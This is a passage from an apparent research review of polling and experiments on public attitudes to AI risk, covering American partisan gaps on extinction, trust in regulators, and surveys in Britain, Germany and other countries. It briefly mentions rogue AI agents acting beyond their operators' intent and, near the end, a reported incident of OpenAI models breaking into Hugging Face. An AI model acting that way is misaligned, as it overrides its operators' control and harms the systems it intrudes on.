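Some of the variation comes from which answers count as concern. In Quinnipiac's poll, the 73% consisted of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, so a newspaper could truthfully report either a large majority or a minority. This choice affects the gap between the parties less. Annenberg's data give only weak support to the theory that the gap exists because Republicans share the worry but feel it less intensely. On children's safety online, the gap is 9 points for any negative expectation and 11 for "very negative", while on jobs it narrows from 16 points to 11.

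People's concern about extinction may also differ from how likely they think it is. Someone may reasonably be very concerned about a 2% chance of extinction, while others may think it likely but have decided not to dwell on it. An earlier YouGov poll found that people ranked nine possible causes of human extinction somewhat differently by concern and by likelihood. AI ranked near the bottom on likelihood, with 44% considering it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons.

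In June 2026, 27% of voters told The Argument, a political magazine, that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Some opinion may have shifted over the summer, but it is also much easier to agree that a risk is moderate than that extinction is likely. Neither answer amounts to terror, despite the title of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), which reported a Politico poll from the same week as the September poll.

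The gap between the parties depends on which harm the question asks about. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to worry about technology's effect on the environment (75% against 39%) and on discrimination (70% against 44%). Republicans worried more about its effect on moral values (75% against 63%). These gaps follow the parties' existing concerns. The gap on the end of the human race was 9 points, compared with 36 on the environment.

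Answers to questions about regulation reflect attitudes to government as well as to AI. Although the parties in Eom's survey saw nearly equal risks, 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research, so the more pro-government party was also more willing to pay for the technology. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought the government had regulated AI too much. The 22-point gap over whether more regulation was needed arose mostly because 31% of Republicans, but only 12% of Democrats, thought the current amount was about right.

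Respondents can also have different things in mind. Before asking about risk, Eom and colleagues described AI with examples such as self-driving cars, face recognition in photo applications and film recommendations. They also mentioned military uses, but nothing in the list would have led respondents to think mainly about a system escaping human control.

The 17-point gap on extinction is between liberals and conservatives, and leaves out moderates. The gap between Democrats and Republicans would probably be smaller, because both parties include moderates. Party gaps also depend on how pollsters count independents who lean towards a party. In July 2026, 26% of adults called themselves Republicans and 28% Democrats. When pressed, a further 17% leaned Republican and 20% leaned Democratic. Pollsters who count leaners with the parties tend to report smaller gaps than those who keep them separate,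 because leaners have weaker loyalties.

In September 2026, prominent figures in the AI industry warned about rogue AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own in ways their operators did not intend. Polls taken afterwards do not show a uniform surge in alarm. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between a news agency and a research institute, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which stood at 53%.

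The warnings may have affected fear of autonomous systems more than views on how fast AI should be developed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered a similar choice two weeks later, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Even then, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing so by themselves, the danger most existential-risk advocates emphasise.

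None of these explanations fully accounts for the difference between a two-point gap between the parties in October 2025 and a 24-point gap eleven months later. Both questions were about AI's risks in general, and both figures count only strong answers. Most likely, the parties moved apart during 2026, but nobody can say precisely how far, because no pollster asked Democrats and Republicans the same question about extinction at both dates.

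Opinion on local data centres did not follow this pattern. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 rounds, so it could track changes in individuals' views. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, a slightly larger increase.

### Which party voters prefer on AI

Polls that ask which party would handle AI better show no clear advantage for either, and the results depend heavily on whether voters can answer "neither". Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters this question in April 2026, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 13% chose the Democrats.

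An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters had offered more options a few weeks earlier. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 20% preferred the Republicans on AI, 19% preferred the Democrats, 33% considered both parties inadequate, and 24% saw little difference between them. More than half had no preference, and most of them would have chosen a side if asked Fox's question.

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026), 24% of adults agreed with the Republicans on AI policy, 21% with the Democrats and 51% with neither. The highest share agreeing with neither party on any other issue was 33%, on the budget deficit, and on immigration it was only 21%. Just 17% of adults agreed strongly with either party on AI. Voters had not attached the issue to a party by July, even though the parties' supporters were already giving different answers about regulation.

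### Trust in government and companies

After the White House changed hands, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less trust in the federal government to regulate AI, though ownership of the issue did not reverse. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the share was 61% among Republicans and 74% among Democrats. The gap between the parties swung by 29 points, 20 of which came from the change among Democrats.

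The swing was well under way by March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. Anderson and Bishop describe a survey of 3,605 adults in which 54% of Republicans, but only 36% of Democrats, trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats, 54% trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans.

Democrats' views were hard to measure in 2026 because most wanted the government to do more about AI, and most doubted that it could do so effectively. A Democrat who hesitates over a question about "giving the federal government the power" to stop a dangerous system may be thinking about the president rather than the system. Majorities of both parties lacked confidence in the government, so the same problem applies to Republicans, though to a lesser degree.

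The public was not clearly divided by party over pre-emption. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 which level of government should take the lead, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government, and 15% of each party chose the states. A third of all respondents were unsure.

Each party's confidence in companies shifted in the same direction as its trust in government, but by less. In 2024, according to Pew, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats, while the national figure was 59% in both years.

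Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports company ratings from a Harris Poll on corporate reputations. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The gap for Anthropic was one point, and the company ranked 15th out of 100, while OpenAI ranked 68th. If many people had accepted Trump's "radical left" label for Anthropic, Republicans should have rated the company much lower than Democrats did. However, the ratings measure general reputation, not political associations, and many respondents may not have heard about the dispute.

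### How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

Most American voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their top political issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. While 27% considered extinction from AI likely, only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% considered extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

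By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but voters who believed AI would probably kill everyone seem to have been barely more likely than others to rank it as a priority. People may tell an interviewer that extinction is "likely" without holding a belief that affects anything else they do, or they may think that politicians can't help.

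In Pew's July survey, few adults named AI as their top issue unprompted, but most expressed concern when asked about it. Pew asked half the sample (1,793 adults) to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and 2% mentioned technology or AI, while 27% mentioned an economic issue. Pew asked the other half how concerned they were about AI's role in the economy, and 49% were very concerned and 31% somewhat concerned. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, but Daniller and colleagues note that the parties differed less on this than on housing or healthcare costs.

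The 56% in the election poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite is also a prompted figure. A voter can call any number of issues major factors, and being reminded of an issue makes it easier to do so. The unprompted 2% is the better guide to what would decide a vote in July 2026, although it predates the September warnings.

Jain thinks this could change quickly if the danger came to feel real to people, and compares it with abortion. Polls before 2022 gave little hint of how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. The comparison is only partly apt, because the two parties already had well-known positions on abortion and angry voters knew whom to punish, while half the public agrees with neither party on AI.

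### Polls from advocacy groups

Advocacy groups pay for many of the polls that politicians hear about. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group, is among the most active. In one item from a June 2026 survey, AIPI (2026) told respondents that the federal government had been working with major companies to let experts test advanced models before release. It listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among the dangers the tests would look for, then described what supporters of the idea believed.

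A question like this measures what people think after a short briefing. That can be useful, because most people know little about pre-release testing and a campaign would brief them anyway. But it overstates how many people already hold the view, and opponents with a good advertising budget would brief them differently. Readers can judge such a question by whether it presents the opponents' case at the same length and as specifically as the supporters', and whether it mentions any drawback. Quinnipiac's question mentions slowing development.

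If every respondent reads the same slanted briefing, support might rise equally in both parties, leaving the gap between them intact. But if the briefing says the federal government is already doing something, Republicans polled while Trump is president can infer that their own side approves, which could close a gap that would otherwise appear.

A poll finding is also more credible when a pollster with no stake in the outcome gets a similar result. Tech Brew noted in 2025 that AIPI's findings of agreement across party lines resembled those of the University of Maryland and of a YouGov poll for the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Quinnipiac's finding of 86% support for safety standards also supports the general direction of AIPI's results. These similarities don't confirm any particular AIPI percentage, especially one from a press release that omits the question. Because advocacy groups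 can choose which results to publish, the full questionnaire is more informative than its most striking number.

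## Opinion surveys in other countries

Outside the United States, surveys show only small differences between left and right on whether governments should regulate AI, but larger ones on particular uses, such as policing and welfare. Most of these surveys had no question about extinction, and the most detailed date from 2024 and 2025, before the American parties moved apart on AI.

### An experiment in seven countries

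The broadest comparison is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The average answer on whether AI requires regulation was on the "agree" side in all seven countries.

Agreement of this kind costs the respondent nothing, since a person can say yes to regulation, to safety and to innovation one after another. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also ran a conjoint experiment, which makes people choose between packages whose features a computer has combined at random. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI. It had three features with two options each, so there were eight possible proposals. One pair might look like this:

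| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where the rules apply | National level | International level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety or may distrust technology firms, and a single choice cannot show which. But other respondents see safety combined with technology firms, or innovation with government. Over thousands of random pairs, safety proposals and innovation proposals include government authority equally often, and international rules equally often. So if people choose the safety proposals more, the purpose must be the reason. Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, for a total of 256,302 proposals across all respondents.

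People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 percentage points. Government authority and international rules each had an advantage of only about 3 points. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety over innovation, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

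Preferences differed greatly between countries. In the table below, a negative number means that people preferred the opposite option, and an asterisk marks a preference so small that it could be due to chance.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over firms (points) | International over national (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.54 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
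| Germany | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 4.77 | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 5.59 | 1* | 10 | −4 |

China's preference for safety is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. India's preference narrowly misses the same threshold, partly because few Indians with little schooling joined the online panel. The survey company compensated by giving some of them more than 17 times the average weight, which makes the estimate less certain. Without the weights, the preference is statistically significant in both countries. It probably exists, but it is much smaller than Britain's.

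Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but cared least about whether the regulation aimed at safety. Wanting the state to take charge of AI is evidently different from wanting it to be cautious. Advocates who treat support for regulation as support for slowing AI down could therefore badly misjudge opinion in some countries.

Americans preferred safety to innovation by 17 points. However, Lundgren and Tallberg calculate that the US government's current approach roughly matches the least popular of the eight combinations (innovation, technology firms and national rules).

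### Left and right in the pooled results

To measure ideology, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether incomes should be more equal, whether businesses should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare. Ideology barely predicted people's answers about AI. On the seven-point question about regulation, people on the left scored 0.09 higher than those in the centre and people on the right scored 0.04 lower, and both differences could be due to chance. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

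People on the left and right also chose similar proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before the survey that those on the left would favour government rules over self-regulation more strongly than those on the right, but they found only a modest difference.

Across the whole sample, ideology was almost unrelated to support for regulation, even before adjusting for how risky people think AI is. The correlation was 0.02, on a scale where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. The adjustment could have hidden an ideological difference if people on the right wanted less regulation because they saw less risk, but people further to the right saw slightly more risk, with a correlation of 0.10.

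Respondents' preferences varied more with social position than with ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with those who had none of the three. The first group's preference for safety was 8 to 9 points weaker, and its preference for government authority was stronger by about the same amount. These differences may partly reflect where respondents live, since China and India had the largest shares of high-income respondents and the weakest preferences for safety.

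Combining countries also limits the finding on ideology. The appendix reports results by country and by ideology, but not by ideology within each country. If left and right differed by 14 points in one country and not at all in the other six, the average gap would be 2 points, which would be easy to miss. Combining countries can also hide a gap that exists in all of them. If left-wing respondents were most common in China, where safety matters least to people's choices, the left could care more about safety than the right in every country and still look no different overall.

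The three ideology questions are also all about economics, so a religious traditionalist who wants generous welfare would count as left-wing. Malka and colleagues' surveys show that such people are common outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask which party people supported, so their study cannot show whether voters were following party cues.

American Republicans and Democrats were still almost equally worried about AI in the autumn of 2025, so one would expect to find no ideological divide that December even in a country that was about to develop one. The result is good evidence that views on AI regulation did not follow left and right at the end of 2025, but much weaker evidence that other countries will avoid the American pattern.

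The phrase "people's safety against AI harms" can also mean protection from a wrongful arrest or an unfair dismissal. The questions on warfare came closest to the concerns of existential-risk advocates, since their introduction described weapons that can operate with little or no human oversight. The preference for safety was 14 points on warfare, compared with 12 in each of the other two areas. None of the questions mentioned extinction or a general loss of control over AI.

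### Political values and party in Britain

British evidence shows more clearly where politics matters. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) measured two kinds of political values separately in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report. One scale runs from left to right on economic questions, and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on questions of tradition, obedience and punishment. A "libertarian" on the second scale may be happy with high taxes and a large state, unlike the American libertarians who oppose AI regulation.

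Sippy and colleagues compared the third of respondents at one end of each scale with the third at the other end. They asked people how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI, then subtracted concern from benefit. Scores could range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means benefits outweigh concerns.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
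| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

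The right was more favourable than the left to every use except driverless cars, and most of these differences remained after Sippy and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills. The widest gaps are on policing and welfare, which Britons argued about long before AI. Someone who trusts the police to identify suspects will probably also trust them with a better tool for doing it. The left and right differ by only 0.1 on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are the closest of the eight to the systems that existential-risk advocates fear.

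The left and right also worried about different things. Discrimination in the use of AI to decide welfare claims concerned 23% of the left and 8% of the right. Job losses from robotic care assistants concerned 62% of the left and 44% of the right. Discrimination and job losses are the AI ethics camp's main subjects, so a British campaign about them would start with a more left-wing audience.

Political differences were smaller on regulation. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 76% of the left and 70% of the right chose laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest, as did 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. Fewer people chose assurance from a government regulator (58% of the left and 55% of the right). Most of these gaps are statistically significant, but income and digital skills predicted the answers better than politics did.

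The six-point gap between the British left and right is small, given that comparing only the outer thirds of a scale leaves out everyone in the middle and normally makes a gap look bigger. It is also much smaller than the 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey on whether the government had regulated AI too little. But the two questions are not equivalent, because respondents in Britain could choose as many reassuring measures as they liked, and a person may find laws reassuring without thinking that the country needs more of them.

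The British Social Attitudes chapter conflicts less with Lundgren and Tallberg than its title suggests. Both found that ideology had little to do with support for regulating AI. The British researchers also asked about who would use AI and on whom, and most of the disagreement was over those questions.

Voters for different parties differed more when YouGov asked Britons about a tax on work done by AI. Overall, 47% supported the tax and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last general election, compared with 38% among Conservative voters and 34% among voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The gap between the most and least supportive groups is 24 points, about as wide as the largest American gap on AI's risks. But this question is as much about taxation as about AI, and people on the left tend to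 favour taxes on business more. Even Reform voters were slightly more likely to support the tax (34%) than to oppose it (31%).

Sippy and colleagues expected technology regulation to become more contentious in British politics. The vote on an AI tax suggests this could happen even if the parties' voters still agree that AI needs rules, because they might disagree about who should pay for its effects.

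### Party supporters in Germany

Germany is a useful test because it has several sizeable parties and, according to *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), less partisan conflict over online content than the United States. In March 2024, the paper's survey asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans how important four features were in choosing an AI service: accuracy, reduction of bias, promotion of positive social values, and safety, which the question defined as measures to stop the AI from producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content.

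Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats rated all four features as more important than other people did. On a seven-point scale, Green supporters rated safety 0.31 higher. Democrats rated it 0.16 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Green supporters rated reducing bias 0.40 higher and Democrats rated it 0.05 higher, and this difference between the countries was statistically significant.

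Party appeared to matter at least as much in Germany as in the United States, partly because of the method. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch compared people who had the same position on a left–right or liberal–conservative scale. Most American liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology also removes much of the usual gap between the parties. The German Greens are one of several left-leaning parties, so the adjustment removes less of what distinguishes them.

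The German comparison is also between Green supporters, about 15% of the sample, and everyone else. It cannot show whether supporters of the far-right Alternative for Germany differ from Christian Democrats, or whether Social Democrats agree with the Greens. Because Germany is governed by coalitions, those differences could decide whether a law passes.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think supporters were taking cues from their parties, since the Greens had campaigned for strict rules on online misinformation and hate speech. Their single survey cannot establish this, because the Greens may have attracted people who already wanted such rules. Party also mattered less than sex. Across the two countries, women rated safety 0.51 higher than men did, while Green and Democratic supporters rated it about half that much higher than other people did.

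### Extinction, by party

In a December 2025 YouGov survey of 1,287 British adults, 29% were very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned about AI's threat to humanity, while 20% were not very or not at all concerned. But few people raise the subject unprompted. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), respondents listed what they thought were the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without being given any suggestions. An estimated 9% of adults named AI, and 10% named natural disasters. American polls show a similar contrast between prompted and unprompted answers.

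YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden rise in the share of Britons who considered AI a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking the question. More recently, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry after a week of public warnings. These national figures cannot show whether the increase came from every party's voters or mostly from one side, as YouGov found in the United States.

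In a two-party country, a large enough national majority implies a majority in both parties, but this does not hold when there are five or six parties. If 75% of Britons are concerned about AI's threat to humanity, a party with a quarter of the electorate could in principle have no concerned voters. Such an extreme result is unlikely, but only a breakdown by party can show how far the concern extends across parties.

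In Britain, YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,747 adults about human extinction in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. It sorted the answers by people's votes in the 2019 general election and the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The tables have columns for Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters but none for Reform UK or the Greens. On 10 September 2026, the company asked a more direct question, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), which offered "realistic" and "unrealistic" as answers. People can call an outcome realistic without being concerned about it, so the answers do not continue either of the earlier series.

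The available polls cover both views on human extinction and respondents' politics only in the United States and Britain. The American figures are a much better guide to change because they come from the same question in 2023 and 2026. Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked about extinction, so their work doesn't show how opinion on it divides politically in Germany, Brazil, China, India and South Africa.

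Given these gaps in the evidence, the divide over extinction may be a product of American politics in 2025 and 2026, with little equivalent elsewhere. It may also already exist, or be starting to form, in other countries without any pollster having measured it. The near absence of an ideological divide over regulation makes the first possibility somewhat more likely, but American views on regulation and extinction have not changed together, so views on one don't reliably predict views on the other.

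Comparing the views of small parties' supporters would require larger samples than most polls use. In a British poll of 1,287 people, about 129 respondents would support a party with 10% support. The margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 12 points, so a gap of 10 points could be due to chance. To reduce the margin to 5 points, a pollster would need about 770 supporters of each party, which means a national sample of roughly 7,700. To detect a trend, the pollster would have to repeat the survey with the same wording.

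## Experiments on party cues, messages and messengers

The 17-point gap between American liberals and conservatives over the risk of extinction from AI may exist because liberals followed politicians and commentators they trust, or because they already distrusted large companies and so reacted more strongly as AI companies grew. A poll would find the same gap either way, so the gap does not show that politics changed anyone's mind.

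*Support for AI Development* (2024), which measures American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. It suggests that people's support for a powerful technology may depend on how much power their own party holds. But Elon Musk had also just helped elect Trump, and that alone could have made Republicans more favorable to the industry.

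Experiments avoid the problem by assigning people to messages at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. Suppose researchers ask 3,000 people about a law on licences for the most powerful AI systems. A third read only the proposal, a third also read that Democratic leaders support it, and a third also read that Republican leaders do. If support among Republicans is 60% in the first group, 45% in the second and 70% in the third, the Democratic cue lowers Republican support by 15 points and the Republican cue raises it by 10.

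### Party cues on AI policy

No published experiment appears to have run this test on a proposal about extinction. The closest ones deal with elections, present harms and regulation.

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) varied both the content of a message about AI and its source in a representative survey of Americans. This design can separate the effect of the message from the effect of its source. The messages covered racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models. The abstract doesn't report results, and even a strong effect on these subjects might not carry over to extinction, which has a much shorter history in party politics than race or jobs.

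*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports another experiment, in which people read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. They were also asked whether governments should immediately stop and forbid the development of powerful AI for the time being. In a sample of 1,477 people who mostly liked the Republicans and disliked the Democrats, 41% said yes. Many of them had just read about the deception, which may have raised the figure. Still, 41% is a large share of a Republican-leaning group to support a position that goes further than that of most AI safety organisations.

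The most useful results by party come from *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which reports a survey of almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank. The survey included extra respondents in five Republican states and Michigan. Each respondent considered one candidate for Congress with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harms to children, limit state regulation of AI, or speed up permits for data centres' power supply. Respondents said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

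Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who supported liability for harms to children, and Harris voters favoured Democratic candidates who did. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-aligned voters turned against Republican candidates who supported pre-emption, but in the most Democratic states they favoured such candidates. Nationally, they were close to neutral. Democrats strongly opposed both pre-emption and faster permits.

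The sponsor has a stake in these results, since it has repeatedly warned against pre-emption. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. Their conclusions are less neutral. They write that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners" for politicians, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding about Republicans in Democratic states. Because the survey randomly assigned the candidate each person saw but not where they lived, the contrast between states in that finding may reflect other differences between their Republicans.

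This experiment also does the reverse of a party-cue test, by measuring how a candidate's position on AI changes people's view of the candidate. Learning that a Republican supported pre-emption might have made a loyal Republican more favourable to it, but the survey would not have detected this.

A trial by Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, will test identity more directly, though not party identity. Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people by 1 November 2026. Participants first say what they expect AI to do. A computer then assigns them to reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. Afterwards, they answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social problems. If those who reflect on an economic group give more to one organisation and those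 who reflect on a cultural group give more to another, a person's response to AI depends partly on which identity they have in mind.

Wang's entry in the trial registry, last updated on 6 September, lists no results. The trial can't show whether identity changes beliefs about what AI will do, because participants report their expectations before they reflect on their identity. The policy questions cover inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, but not extinction. With 800 people, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two identity groups only if their responses differ by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). That would be a large effect for a short writing task, so a null result wouldn't rule out smaller ones.

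### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim by critics in the AI ethics camp that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Their three online experiments had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

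Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. This question combined an outcome's likelihood with its severity, so the later experiments also asked about likelihood and impact separately.

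The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so they raised the probabilities to compensate.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
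|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 1% |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 1% |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 25% |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 1% |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 22% |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 56% |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 37% |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 71% |
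| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 5.1% |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 67% |

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not reliably lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. People in the third experiment thought AI was both more likely and more able to cause present harms than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

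One result does fit the critics' theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, though the drop narrowly missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one picked at random, so it looks like a fluke. However, the third experiment had no British participants, so nobody has checked whether the drop came from the British half of the second experiment's sample.

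Hoes and Gilardi do not break down their results by party or country. They balanced their samples for ideology, so the effects are averages across liberals and conservatives. If the headlines had moved liberals by 0.56 points and conservatives by nothing, the average would still have been 0.28. The experiments took place in early 2024, well before American liberals and conservatives moved apart on extinction. The average is good evidence that the headlines didn't distract Americans at that time, but it can't show that conservatives would respond to the same headlines in 2026.

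Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the finding concerns individuals, which leaves open the complaint that funders and regulators who put resources into extinction risk have fewer left for everything else.

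### Messages and messengers

Toscano and Stone also asked voters whether they agreed with statements by five public figures. In the best-known result, voters preferred the statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley to those by the investor Marc Andreessen. The sponsor's summary, the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, names the speakers in its highlights, but the researchers hid the names from voters to avoid bias. The test therefore compares messages, and a Democrat who agreed with Hawley's words might have rejected them if his name had been attached.

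Of all voters, 60% agreed with the Pope that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Hawley that AI works against "the working man" and is installing a rich elite. Fewer agreed with Sam Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress (38%, with 18% disagreeing) or David Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies can win (35%, with 21% disagreeing). Voters were also asked about Andreessen's statement that AI is possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created and that spreading it is a moral obligation, and 32% agreed while 31% disagreed.

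These figures do not show that warnings beat optimism in general, because the Pope's statement is milder than Andreessen's. The Pope asks engineers to be conscientious, which even an AI enthusiast could accept, while Andreessen praises AI about as strongly as anyone could. Hawley's statement is a better comparison with Andreessen's because it is just as extreme in the other direction. It did better by 12 points, which suggests a real audience for the populist case against AI companies. None of the statements mentioned extinction. Toscano and Stone report the answers for all voters together, so the test does not show whether Republicans and Democrats liked the same statements.

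In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on several themes with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for campaign and advocacy bodies, use the result to argue for leading with everyday harms. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding, since a headline can persuade readers that AI might cause a catastrophe without making them want to act.

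Evidence about named messengers is thinner. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

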